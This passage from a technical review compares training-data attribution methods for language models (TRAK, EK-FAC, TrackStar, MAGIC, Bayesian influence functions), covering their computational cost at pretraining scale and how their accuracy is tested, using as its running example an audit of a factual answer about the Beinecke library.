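Random projection makes gradients small enough to store by multiplying each one by a random matrix, which reduces billions of entries to perhaps a few thousand. This can work because influence scores are computed from dot products, which random projections approximately preserve according to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used method of this kind. Tong and colleagues divide its core into three steps. TRAK first approximates the trained network by a linear function of its parameters, so that each example's gradient acts as a list of features. It then projects these gradients to *k* dimensions. Finally, it applies a formula for approximate leave-one-out effects, usually in a simplified form:

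$$\ell'_i\; s_q^\top\,(S^\top S)^{-1}\,s_i$$

The vectors *s*ᵢ and *s*_q are the projected gradients of the training example and the query, and the matrix *S* contains the projected gradients of all training examples. The *k*-by-*k* matrix *S*ᵀ*S* stands in for the Hessian. The factor ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output on example *i*, which is close to zero if the model already predicts that example well.

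A larger *k* preserves the dot products better but takes more computing resources. In the TRAK experiments, accuracy rose with *k* up to a point and then fell. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because a coarser projection also smooths out noise. Tong and colleagues show that linearization and projection can both distort the exact ranking of training examples, although examples with very large influence still stand out from those with very little. Their main proofs assume that the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

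TRAK also averages scores over several models and shrinks small scores to zero, assuming that only a few examples matter for each prediction. That assumption may not fit language models well, because Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many sequences.

The projection matrix can itself be too large. For a layer whose weights form a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, reducing the gradient to 4,096 numbers with an ordinary random matrix would require about 69 billion random entries. LoGra, which Choe and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead keeps the gradient as a matrix and multiplies it by one small matrix on each side. Two 64-by-4,096 matrices reduce the gradient to 64 by 64, which is also 4,096 numbers, with only about half a million random entries. According to *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024),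 this is equivalent to a two-sided projection that the TracIn paper had already described.

### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the gradients at full size and simplifies the curvature. It relies on the fact that, for a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the loss gradient at its output.

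The method treats layers as independent, which splits the curvature into one block per layer. Within a layer, it assumes the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the output. The block then factors into two much smaller matrices, which describe how the inputs vary together and how the output gradients vary together. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, the full block has about 281 trillion entries, and the two factors have about 17 million each. Inverting the factors separately is equivalent to inverting their product.

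The independence assumption is only roughly true, so EK-FAC corrects for this by keeping the directions (eigenvectors) that the two factors imply and remeasuring the curvature along each one from data. In tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, this correction hardly changed the rankings, so they used the uncorrected version, K-FAC, for their main results.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They covered the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, but not the attention layers. For each query, they multiplied the query gradient by the inverse curvature once, then took its dot product with the gradient of every candidate document. The full document gradients are too large to store, so the program has to recompute them for each new query. To reduce this computation, the researchers searched only documents that shared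 distinctive words with the query, or processed many queries in one pass.

The extra pass is due to the full-size gradients, not the factored curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues combined K-FAC with random projection so that they could store a short vector for each training example and reuse it for any query.

### TrackStar

TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues introduced, combines several earlier ideas and adds one of its own. For any example *z*, it computes a corrected gradient

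$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and scales it to length 1. The influence of a training example on a query is the dot product of the two resulting vectors, so it always lies between −1 and 1.

Dividing by √*V* is the optimizer correction. *V* is a running estimate of each parameter's average squared gradient, which optimizers such as Adam and Adafactor keep during training. Without this correction, a few parameters with unusually large gradients on almost all text would dominate every score. TrackStar applies it before the projection *P* because the projection combines gradients from different parameters, which can then no longer be scaled separately.

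*R* is the curvature approximation, and it includes the new idea. Chang and colleagues asked their model to complete thousands of facts with fixed templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". With ordinary curvature, the top results tended to be pages that resembled the template. They therefore mixed in a second matrix, estimated from the gradients of the test questions:

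$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$$

Features that the test questions share produce high curvature in *R*_eval, and the inverse reduces their weight. If many questions have the form "When did X open?", this would discount pages that merely use the word "opened" and give relatively more weight to pages about the Beinecke. They chose λ so that the correction reduced the weight of about 1,000 of the 65,536 projected components.

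Scaling to length 1 limits the effect of training examples with large gradients, as in gradient cosine. It also removes information that might be useful for checking confidence, so a score of 0.3 does not mean that the log-probability of "1963" would fall by 0.3, or by any other particular amount, without the page. And because *R* depends on the set of test questions, a page's score for one question can change if the auditor changes the others. TrackStar scores are therefore best read as a ranking for one batch of questions.

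Sindlinger and colleagues tested a version of TrackStar without the optimizer correction, so their results do not quite describe the original method.

### Following the training run

The influence function uses only the final parameters, so it doesn't account for the order of training, which can matter a great deal. Suppose θ starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each of the same five numbers in turn. If the 10 comes last, θ ends at 7.06, and skipping the 10 lowers it by 2.94. If the 10 comes first, θ ends at 4.44, and skipping the 10 lowers it by only 0.31, because each of the four later steps halves its effect.

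For language models, the obvious case is a document from pretraining. The Beinecke article may have shaped the model early on, and months of further training, including post-training on different data, may then have weakened its effect. Unrolling methods account for this by treating the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiating through it. If an example appears once, at step *k*, in a batch of *B* examples, the effect of giving it more weight is

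$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\varepsilon}=-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_k)$$

The term on the right is the push that the example gave when the model trained on it. Each bracket stands for a later step and shrinks the push in directions of high curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, about half a percent of the push would survive 50 more steps if the curvature were 1, compared with 95% if it were 0.01.

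Calculating this exactly requires the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, proposed a cheaper approximation called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each, so a handful of checkpoints is enough. Within a segment of *K* steps, SOURCE multiplies the part of the gradient that lies along a direction of curvature σ by

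$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

In steep directions, the multiplier is close to 1/σ, as in the influence function's inverse Hessian. In flat directions, it levels off at η*K* because training ends before the parameters can move further. If η*K* is 10 and the curvature is 0.001, the multiplier is about 10 rather than 1,000. That is almost the same as adding damping of 0.1, so SOURCE explains damping as an effect of limited training and sets its size at about 1/(η*K*). To score a page from pretraining, SOURCE then multiplies the result by the fraction that later segments preserve. Bae and colleagues use EK-FAC to approximate the curvature at each checkpoint, which multiplies the computation by the number of checkpoints.

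### Exact metagradients

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations and computes the derivative exactly. It fixes the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that the weights on the training examples determine the trained model. The model's output is then a function of those weights, and its gradient with respect to them is the exact influence function. A gradient taken through training is called a metagradient.

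The calculation runs backwards through training, starting with how the final parameters affect the output. At each step, it loads the training state and the batch, records how much each example in the batch contributed through that step, and then computes how the output depends on the state before that step. Each training example's score is the sum of its contributions.

This requires the states in reverse order. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that recreates states as needed instead of storing them all. For example, it might split 1,000 training steps into ten segments and save only the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last 100 steps, saving every tenth state, and reruns the last ten steps, saving every state. After differentiating through those ten states, it deletes them and moves to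 the previous ten. It holds about 30 states at once instead of 1,000, but has to repeat each stretch of training a few times.

Most earlier methods estimate a document's average effect over many possible training runs, because retraining with a new random order gives a somewhat different model even if the data stays the same. MAGIC instead estimates the document's effect on the particular run that produced the model. That seems the right target for a check on entitlement, since the user received an answer from one model.

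Even an exact derivative only approximates the effect of removing training examples. When one number is removed from a set of five, for example, the exact influence function can give a change in the mean of −1.0 when the true change is −1.25. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's predictions also became less accurate as they removed more of the data.

MAGIC also needs smooth training, in which small changes to the data weights cause only small changes to the gradient. Standard training often isn't smooth, and Engstrom and colleagues found that it frequently gave infinite metagradients. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the method then can't score any document used before that. Long runs can also fail. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found in *MathaMAGICal* that scores for a full run overflowed on a model with 86 million parameters,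 while scores for short stretches of training agreed with retraining.

Each query needs its own backward run, which in practice takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs for large sets of queries. Because differentiation is linear, one run can measure influence on a weighted sum of queries, such as a page's total influence on fifty questions about Yale, but that total does not show which of the fifty the page affected. The paper's methods therefore measure several well-chosen combinations, add a forward calculation after each, and estimate the separate scores from the results.

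### Sampling instead of inverting

Bayesian influence functions replace the inverse Hessian with statistics from many slightly different versions of the model. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, consider a probability distribution over parameters *w* that favors settings with low training loss. They then ask how the average output would change if one example had slightly more weight. A standard result from statistical physics gives the answer:

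$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z,w),\,\phi(w)\big)$$

If the loss on the Beinecke page tends to fall when the log-probability of "1963" rises, the covariance is negative and the influence is positive. Changes to the model that help it predict the page also tend to help it produce the answer.

The formula gives the same estimate as the influence function on the five numbers. With no prior preference for any value, the distribution of θ is a bell curve around 5 with a variance of 1/5. The covariance between θ and the loss on the 10 is −1. Adding one unit of weight to the 10 should therefore raise the mean of θ by about 1.0, and removing the 10 should lower it by the same amount.

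Starting from a trained neural network, Kreer and colleagues sample nearby parameters by repeatedly taking a small gradient step, adding random noise, and pulling the parameters back towards their trained values. At each sample they record the loss on every training example and query, and at the end they compute the covariances between the training and query losses. The pull has the same role as damping, and the leading term of the result is the damped influence function.

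The method works with any differentiable network and needs no separate gradient for each training example. It can also score individual tokens. An auditor could compare the loss on the token "1963" in the news item with the loss on "1963" in the answer to see whether the page's influence comes from the date or from the surrounding text. However, the sampler may not explore the distribution properly. There is also no rigorous rule for choosing the amount of noise or the strength of the pull, both of which affect what the score means.

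### What each method approximates and stores

Attribution methods differ in how much work each new question takes, which matters when checking many answers. Methods that save a short vector for each training example can reuse those vectors, while the others have to return to the training data or rerun training.

| Method | What it approximates | What it must store | New pass over the training data for a new query? |
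|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Loss reductions at selected training steps, without curvature | A few checkpoints | Yes, unless projected gradients from each checkpoint are on file |
| Gradient cosine | Similarity of gradients in the final model, without curvature | One projected gradient per example | No |
| TRAK | Leave-one-out effects in a linearized model with projected gradients | One projected gradient per example and model, plus a small curvature matrix | No |
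| LoGra | Full gradients, by projecting each layer from two sides | One projected gradient per example | No |
| EK-FAC | Damped Gauss–Newton curvature, factored by layer | Eigenvectors and curvature values for each layer | Yes, but one pass can serve a batch of queries |
| TrackStar | Relative influence, with corrections for the optimizer and the type of question | One projected gradient per example, the optimizer's estimates and a curvature matrix | No |
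| SOURCE | The average effect over training, in a few segments | A few checkpoints, with EK-FAC factors for each | Yes, at each relevant checkpoint |
| MAGIC | Removal effects in one particular run, from an exact derivative | The data order and a small set of training states | Yes, a backward run through training for each query or combination |
| Bayesian influence functions | The response of an average over nearby models | The loss on every example at each sampled setting | No, if the sampled models are saved; otherwise the sampling must run again |

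## The cost of attribution at full training scale

TrackStar's original test still appears to be the largest published attribution run over a complete pretraining corpus. Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of English web text, split into 365 million passages, and scored every passage against 5,415 factual questions using an 87 TB index. Current training sets are much larger. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the 7B version of OLMo 2 was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and the 32B version on 6 trillion. By 2024, some developers were training on 15 trillion tokens.

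Attribution at full training scale requires computing gradients over the training data once, then further computation for each question. Building an index adds to the initial work so that each question takes less.

### Building the index

TrackStar stores 65,536 four-byte numbers for every passage, or 95.7 trillion bytes for the whole corpus. That is 87 TB, where a terabyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, as in the calculations below.

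At the same average of 438 tokens per passage, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would have 34 billion passages and need about 8 petabytes of storage. Longer passages would reduce this. The OLMo data that OLMoTrace searches has 4.6 trillion tokens in only 3.2 billion documents, so one vector per document would take about 760 terabytes. But each vector would summarize more text, so a single sentence about the Beinecke would probably be harder to detect.

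A company that trains on 15 trillion tokens could afford eight petabytes of disk space. Computing the gradients costs more, because every passage needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, which takes roughly as much computation as training on it once.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for two open models. For OLMo-3-7B, indexing 2.2 million fine-tuning examples of up to 1,024 tokens took about 68 hours on one Nvidia H200 processor. For Apertus-70B, indexing 3.8 million examples of up to 512 tokens took at least 180 hours on two H200s. At those rates, a pass over 4 trillion tokens with the 7B model would take at least 120,000 processor-hours, or five days on a thousand processors. A pass over 15 trillion tokens with the 70B model would take nearly 2.8 million processor-hours, or almost four months on a thousand processors. Because gradients depend on the model's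 parameters, a new version of the model would need a new index.

A developer might avoid the extra pass by saving gradients during training. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that records each example's gradient during an ordinary training run, including runs with OLMo's own training code. Each gradient reflects the model's parameters at that step, which suits methods that follow the training run, such as TracIn, but not methods that compare gradients in the finished model. In speed tests, the library handled models with up to 110 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs, but each test covered only 512 sequences of 512 tokens.

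### Answering each question

Once an index exists, reading its vectors from disk takes much longer than comparing them with a question. Comparing one question with all of TrackStar's vectors takes about 24 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in roughly a second. In a test on GPT-2, Li and colleagues found that loading stored gradients took 96% of the time. Their machine read about 2 GB per second in the OLMo test. At that speed, one machine would need 46 days to read 8 petabytes, and a thousand machines would need about an hour. Many questions can share one reading, so checking answers in large batches requires far less reading per answer than checking them as users ask.

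In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC, which works without such an index, to 7B and 35B models from the company Cohere. They estimated the curvature once per model, from 100,000 documents. Ranking all the pretraining data for even one question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining itself, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens. They had enough compute for only one pass over that sample and had to keep every question's gradient in memory during the pass, which limited them to about 80 questions.

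A sample like this can show which kinds of documents tend to matter, but it would probably miss the source of a single fact. A 2.5-billion-token sample of a 4-trillion-token training set has a 1 in 1,600 chance of including any particular page. Even if forty pages gave the year the Beinecke opened, the sample would include at least one of them about 2.5% of the time.

Li and colleagues' method, LoRIF, shrinks the index by storing each projected gradient as the product of two vectors rather than as a full matrix. For example, a 32-by-32 matrix has 1,024 entries, while two vectors of length 32 have 64 in total. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the same factorization to store 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

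Li and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 with 233,000 training sequences. The last column of the table gives the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. A perfect method would score 1.

| Method | Storage | Time for 487 questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
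| LoGra, larger vectors | 575 GB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoGra, smaller vectors | 36 GB | 16 seconds | 0.14 |
| LoRIF, larger setting | 511 GB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, smaller setting | 17 GB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |

Compression makes questions hundreds of times faster to answer, but the estimates get worse as the vectors shrink. LoRIF improves this trade-off but doesn't remove it. On OLMo-3-7B, its smallest index used about 40 kilobytes per example. At that size, the index for 15 trillion tokens would shrink from 8 petabytes to about 1.2 petabytes, but the gradient pass would take just as much compute. Li and colleagues tested the large models only on fine-tuning data and left pretraining to future work.

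### What cheaper methods give up

Chen and colleagues tested their sketching methods, which share MAGIC's backward runs between questions, on a 92-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 2,048 examples. With a separate run for each of 500 questions, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.995. The best sketch scored 0.39 with 50 runs and 0.55 with 100. This reduction in runs is useful when each one takes minutes, but in pretraining a single run takes several times as much compute as training the model, so even 50 would be impractical.

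For Bayesian influence functions, Kreer and colleagues list 50 million tokens and about 3 billion parameters as the current limits.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer under study with a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait, such as sycophancy. On 1,000 training examples, this took about as long as an ordinary influence function (1,170 seconds versus 1,161). Simpler approximations were faster, and the fastest, which only measures how strongly each example activates the chosen direction, took 57 seconds. A direction for "sounding certain" might help find fine-tuning data that makes a model overconfident in general. But it would not show whether any training data supports the answer "1963", and finding a direction for every fact would require a separate research project.

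Another option is to run the attribution on a small proxy model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets and checked whether changing the dataset affected them in the same way. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model generally tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model that used 175 times as much computing power. The match was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which are sets of factual questions and so the closest to the Beinecke case. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself only on image classifiers, where it worked well. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with proxies a thousand times smaller.

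The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) warns that proxies are only as accurate as their correlation with the target model. That is a serious weakness for a check on entitlement, which has to explain why the large model gave its answer, because a small proxy may never have learned when the Beinecke opened.

*Influcoder* (2026) instead trains a small text encoder to imitate the target model's influence rankings. Searching with the encoder takes much less computation than computing gradients, but the encoder adds its own errors to those already in the rankings it learned from.

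### Searching first and scoring only the hits

The most obvious way to reduce the computation is to search the training data for likely sources and compute influence only for those. In one set of experiments, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* scored only the 10,000 sequences that best matched each query under a variant of BM25. Computing 10,000 gradients takes minutes or hours even for a large model, so a developer could easily do this for thousands of answers.

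Scoring only the pages that a search finds can provide evidence that a supporting page influenced an answer, but it can't show that support is absent, because the search may have missed some pages. Grosse and colleagues warned that this filtering "significantly biases the results" and hides cases where the model generalizes between texts with few words in common.

If the search finds the Connecticut Public item and its estimated influence is close to zero, the answer might be a guess, or it might rest on a page the search ranked 10,001st, which says the library "welcomed its first readers" in 1963. Flagging or penalizing unsupported confidence depends on telling these cases apart, and this shortcut can't do that.

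Sindlinger and colleagues considered that scoring all the training text would take too much computation, even for models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. For factual questions, they instead scored the sentences known to contain each fact alongside 5 million randomly chosen sentences. An auditor could do the same with search hits, to see whether they have more influence than ordinary text. But a random sample is very unlikely to include a rare source that the search missed, so a negative result would still be weak evidence.

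### Obstacles that more computing cannot remove

Outsiders cannot see the training data of the leading models. Some developers release a model's weights, so outsiders can compute the gradient of an answer, but they have no training gradients to compare it with. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, note that methods that need intermediate checkpoints work on models such as Llama and Qwen only for fine-tuning that researchers do themselves, because these models come with only their final weights.

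Training in several stages complicates attribution even for someone with full access, because users query a model that has been fine-tuned after pretraining. Ruis and colleagues took document gradients from the base models and question gradients from the fine-tuned versions, which follow instructions better. To combine them, they assumed that the curvature of the fine-tuning stage was the identity matrix. This simplification ignores how fine-tuning may strengthen or weaken a document's effect. The LoRIF runs, by contrast, score only fine-tuning examples, so if the model learned the date from a news item in pretraining, that item isn't among the candidates.

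Reinforcement learning makes it less clear what counts as a source. Suppose the model guesses "1963" during training and a grader rewards the guess. The model's own response then becomes a training example, and an attribution method could correctly give it a high score. But any evidence for the date is in whatever the grader used to check it, not in the response. Quirke and colleagues' library can trace behaviour that only a judge can score, using several generated responses weighted by their rewards. This lets an auditor ask more kinds of questions, but a developer would still have to keep the grader's answer keys and references to show that a reward had a factual basis.

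Text written by other models raises a similar problem. If a model wrote an article that gives 1963 as the opening year, attribution can identify the article but not its source, which may be in another company's training data. Forty such articles might all derive from one page, or from one model's guess.

### Who could run the check today

A developer could run the check on its own model, since it has the data, the checkpoints and the computing power. The full gradient pass would be a major expense, perhaps comparable to a training run, so it makes most sense when the model will stay in use and the developer can check thousands of questions at once. No developer appears to have published such a run for a production model. Ruis and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, came closest, but they covered only a sample of the training data.

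Outsiders could run attribution on fully open models such as OLMo. This is already practical for the fine-tuning stage: attribution over the fine-tuning data took three days on a single processor for OLMo-3-7B. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) covers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models from 1B to 32B, whose training data is also public. Most of the evidence about libraries and birthdays is likely to be in the pretraining data, and a full pass over that data would need a large cluster even for a 7B model.

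For closed models, an outside auditor would need the developer to run the check or provide access to the data and weights. The auditor would also need to confirm that the data was complete, since a missing file could make a well-supported answer look like a guess.

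## Testing whether influence estimates are accurate

Suppose a developer runs attribution over the whole training set, and the Connecticut Public item gets a high influence score for "1963". That score is only an estimate. To test such estimates, researchers remove a single example, random subsets, or the examples that a method ranks highest, then retrain the model and compare the actual changes in the model's behavior with the predicted ones.

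### Removing one example

Leave-one-out retraining seems the natural test, because it measures the effect that influence functions estimate. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that their results agree well for simple models such as linear and logistic regression.

Two training runs on identical data can produce different neural networks, which makes the effect of removing one item hard to measure. Suppose the log-probability of "1963" varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing the news item lowers it by 0.01 on average. The difference between one run with the item and one without it would mostly reflect this random variation. To estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.005, a researcher would need 800 runs with the item and 800 without it.

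Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, show that the result of a single retraining is mostly noise. They propose training the model many times with a training example and many times without it, then comparing the two distributions of outputs. This can reveal changes that an average hides. For example, the average probability of "1963" would be 0.5 if every run gave it 0.5, or if half the runs gave it 0.9 and the other half gave it 0.1, but the models would behave very differently in the two cases.

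But a distribution describes what a training recipe tends to produce. The news item could affect the answer in most training runs and still have had no effect in the one that produced the user's model.

### Removing random subsets

The linear datamodeling score tests many estimates at once. Let *a*ᵢ(*q*) be the estimated effect of removing example *i* on the output for question *q*, and let *f*_q(*D*) be the output of a model trained on the data *D*. Researchers draw random subsets *S*, retrain without each one, and calculate

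$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\rho_S\left(\sum_{i\in S}a_i(q),\; f_q(D\setminus S)-f_q(D)\right)$$

where ρ is the rank correlation across the subsets. They then average over questions. Chen and colleagues used 300 retrained models, and removed either 1% or 5% of the data each time. Larger removals have larger effects, which stand out better from the noise.

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would still be 1 if every estimate were ten times too small. Checking confidence requires accurate sizes, because the question is whether the model would still be as sure of its answer if it hadn't been trained on the supporting page.

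A serious mistake about a single example can also barely lower the score. Suppose one news item influences an answer more than any other example, and a method estimates every influence correctly except this one, which it sets to zero. If each subset contains a random 1% of the data, only about three of 300 subsets will include the item. The mistake would lower the score for that question by roughly 0.02.

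Support that many pages share is even harder to test this way. Suppose forty pages give the year the library opened. Even if each retraining leaves out a random half of the data, the chance that it leaves out all forty is about one in a trillion. The test would almost never include a model trained without any of those pages.

Kreer and colleagues also repeated their image-classification experiment with five random seeds. The scores varied substantially between seeds, although the methods largely agreed within each seed. They concluded that either the score is an unreliable measure or influence functions don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

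### Removing the top-ranked examples

Researchers can also delete the examples that a method ranks highest for a question, retrain the model, and check whether it still gives the same answer. This test comes closest to what an auditor wants to know. But if the model still gives the answer, the method may have picked the wrong examples, or it may have picked the right ones and left enough others to teach the same fact.

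A large change is also ambiguous. Deleting thousands of examples about when buildings opened might make the model worse at all questions about opening dates, even if none of the examples mentioned the Beinecke. The test therefore needs two controls: deleting the same number of random examples, and checking the model's answers to similar questions.

### The case against influence functions

In the best-known early criticism, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with the results of retraining image classifiers of various sizes. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. They also depended on training details such as weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, and their accuracy varied a lot between test examples. That variation is the most troublesome finding for an audit,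 because estimates that are accurate on average could still be wrong for the question about the Beinecke.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) partly defended influence estimates in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* They split the gap between these estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. The largest parts arose because the influence formula describes a local change to the trained model, while retraining starts from scratch. The errors from linearizing the problem and solving it approximately were much smaller. The estimates closely matched how the trained model would respond to a small, local change in an example's weight.

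This supports the mathematics, but it doesn't fully justify using influence estimates to check entitlement. The model could have learned the date from a page that has almost no local influence, because the finished model would keep the date even if the page's weight changed slightly. König and colleagues likewise treat reweighting as a substitute for removal, and say the assumptions behind the approximation fail for frontier models.

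Zhe Li, Wei Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that the methods performed poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. The third problem seems less worrying for a short factual answer such as "1963", whose log-probability is very nearly the behaviour of interest, than for a trait such as harmfulness.

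More recently, Luo and colleagues (September 2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found that reweighting examples chosen by influence had little advantage over reweighting examples chosen at random. The influence function is a formula for the effect of reweighting, so the experiment tested what the formula is meant to predict, and the objection that retraining measures something different doesn't apply.

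### The best scores so far

The strongest reply comes from metagradients. The table compares the scores already given for Chen and colleagues' language model with their results on images and with Kreer and colleagues' language-model test of Bayesian influence functions. "Sketch" means the better of Chen and colleagues' two methods for this purpose, using one backward run for every five questions.

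| Method | Model | Training data | Share removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 92M-parameter language model | 2,048 text chunks, fine-tuning only | 1% | 0.995 |
| Sketch | Same | Same | 1% | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 10M-parameter image classifier | 50,000 images | 1% | 0.91 |
| MAGIC | Same | Same | 5% | 0.78 |
| Sketch | Same | Same | 1% | 0.45 |
| EK-FAC | 14M-parameter language model | 4,096 sequences, fine-tuning only | About 50% | 0.22 |
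| Gradient dot product | Same | Same | About 50% | 0.20 |
| Bayesian influence functions | Same | Same | About 50% | 0.11 |

MAGIC's score of 0.995 shows that a derivative can predict almost perfectly how removing training data changes a neural network. Much of the error in other methods therefore comes from their approximations rather than from the basic idea of influence.

The table exaggerates the gap between MAGIC and Bayesian influence functions. Chen and colleagues held all the randomness in training fixed, so their retrained models differed only because of the missing data. They also removed a small share of the data, whereas Kreer and colleagues removed about half. It is fairest to compare Bayesian influence functions' 0.11 with EK-FAC's 0.22 in the same test. The 0.11 was the best result from a wide search over settings, and its standard deviation was also 0.11. Kreer and colleagues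 attribute the low score to poor sampling of nearby models, and on images their method did about as well as EK-FAC.

Fixing the randomness also answers the objection that retraining is noisy. But the near-perfect score covers only a short fine-tuning run on a small model. The same method scored only 0.78 on an image classifier trained on 50,000 images, with 5% of the data removed, and months of pretraining would be a much harder test.

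### Tests on practical tasks

Retraining hundreds of large models takes too much compute, so *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how useful attribution scores are in practice. It used models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to compare attribution with simpler methods on several tasks, and no method was best on every task.

Attribution gave little benefit in choosing pretraining data. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged 49.8% on seven benchmarks after further training on random documents, 50.3% after training on documents chosen by gradient cosine, and 50.6% after training on documents that a simple classifier rated as educational. Gradient cosine took 11 times as much computation as random selection, and BM25 did as well as gradient cosine with almost no extra computation. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for a test of general knowledge scored 60.0%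 with data chosen by the best gradient method, 60.2% with random data, and 62.4% with data chosen by comparing the model's internal representations of texts.

The researchers also hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tested how well each method could find them. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On the 8-billion-parameter model, representation similarity, an attribution method, scored 0.99. But when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style but have the opposite content, its score fell to 0.59. The score of gradient cosine, another attribution method, fell from 0.57 to 0.44. The score of WildGuard, a language model trained to detect unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

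Attribution did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues altered the documents, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google, so that shared words would no longer identify the source. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best gradient method placed 50% of the relevant documents in its top 50, compared with 38% for representation similarity and 31% for BM25. With the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient cosine and representation similarity tied at 63%. EK-FAC could not run on the larger model.

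These tasks measure usefulness, which isn't quite the same as accuracy. A method might estimate influence correctly and still choose poor training data, because the most influential documents for one set of questions may not be the best ones for learning in general. But an auditor who wants to use a gradient method has to show that it is better than a simpler search, and on this evidence, whether it is better depends on the task.

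### Redundancy

Even perfect leave-one-out estimates can hide support when many pages state the same fact, as with the forty pages that all give 1963. Suppose a model trained on *n* pages stating a fact gives the right answer a probability of *n*/(*n* + 1). If only one page states the fact, removing it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0. If fifty pages do, removing one lowers it from 0.9804 to 0.9800.

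The effects of removing each of the fifty pages individually add up to only 0.02, but removing all fifty together would lower the probability by 0.98. A developer who required at least one highly influential source would therefore accept the answer supported by one source and flag the answer supported by fifty.

The auditor could treat the pages as a group and estimate what would happen without any of them, but would first have to find them all. In the illustration, a search that missed one page would leave the probability at 0.5, and a search that missed five would leave it at 0.83. A search could easily miss pages that state the fact in unusual words or in another language, and the model could still learn the answer from them.

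### Saturation

Confidence also weakens the signal through the gradient itself. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log *p*. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Their gradients are

$$\nabla(-\log p)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p\,(1-p)}$$

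The cross-entropy gradient is therefore the log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − *p*. This factor is 0.5 for a token predicted with probability 0.5 and 0.01 for a token predicted with probability 0.99, so the more confident token gets fifty times less weight.

This makes sense for training, because a model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts well. But it causes trouble when someone examines the finished model to find out where it learned a fact. If the model has learned the opening date, it will predict "1963" confidently when it processes the news item again, so the most relevant token will contribute almost nothing to the item's score. Names and phrases that the model still can't predict will contribute much more.

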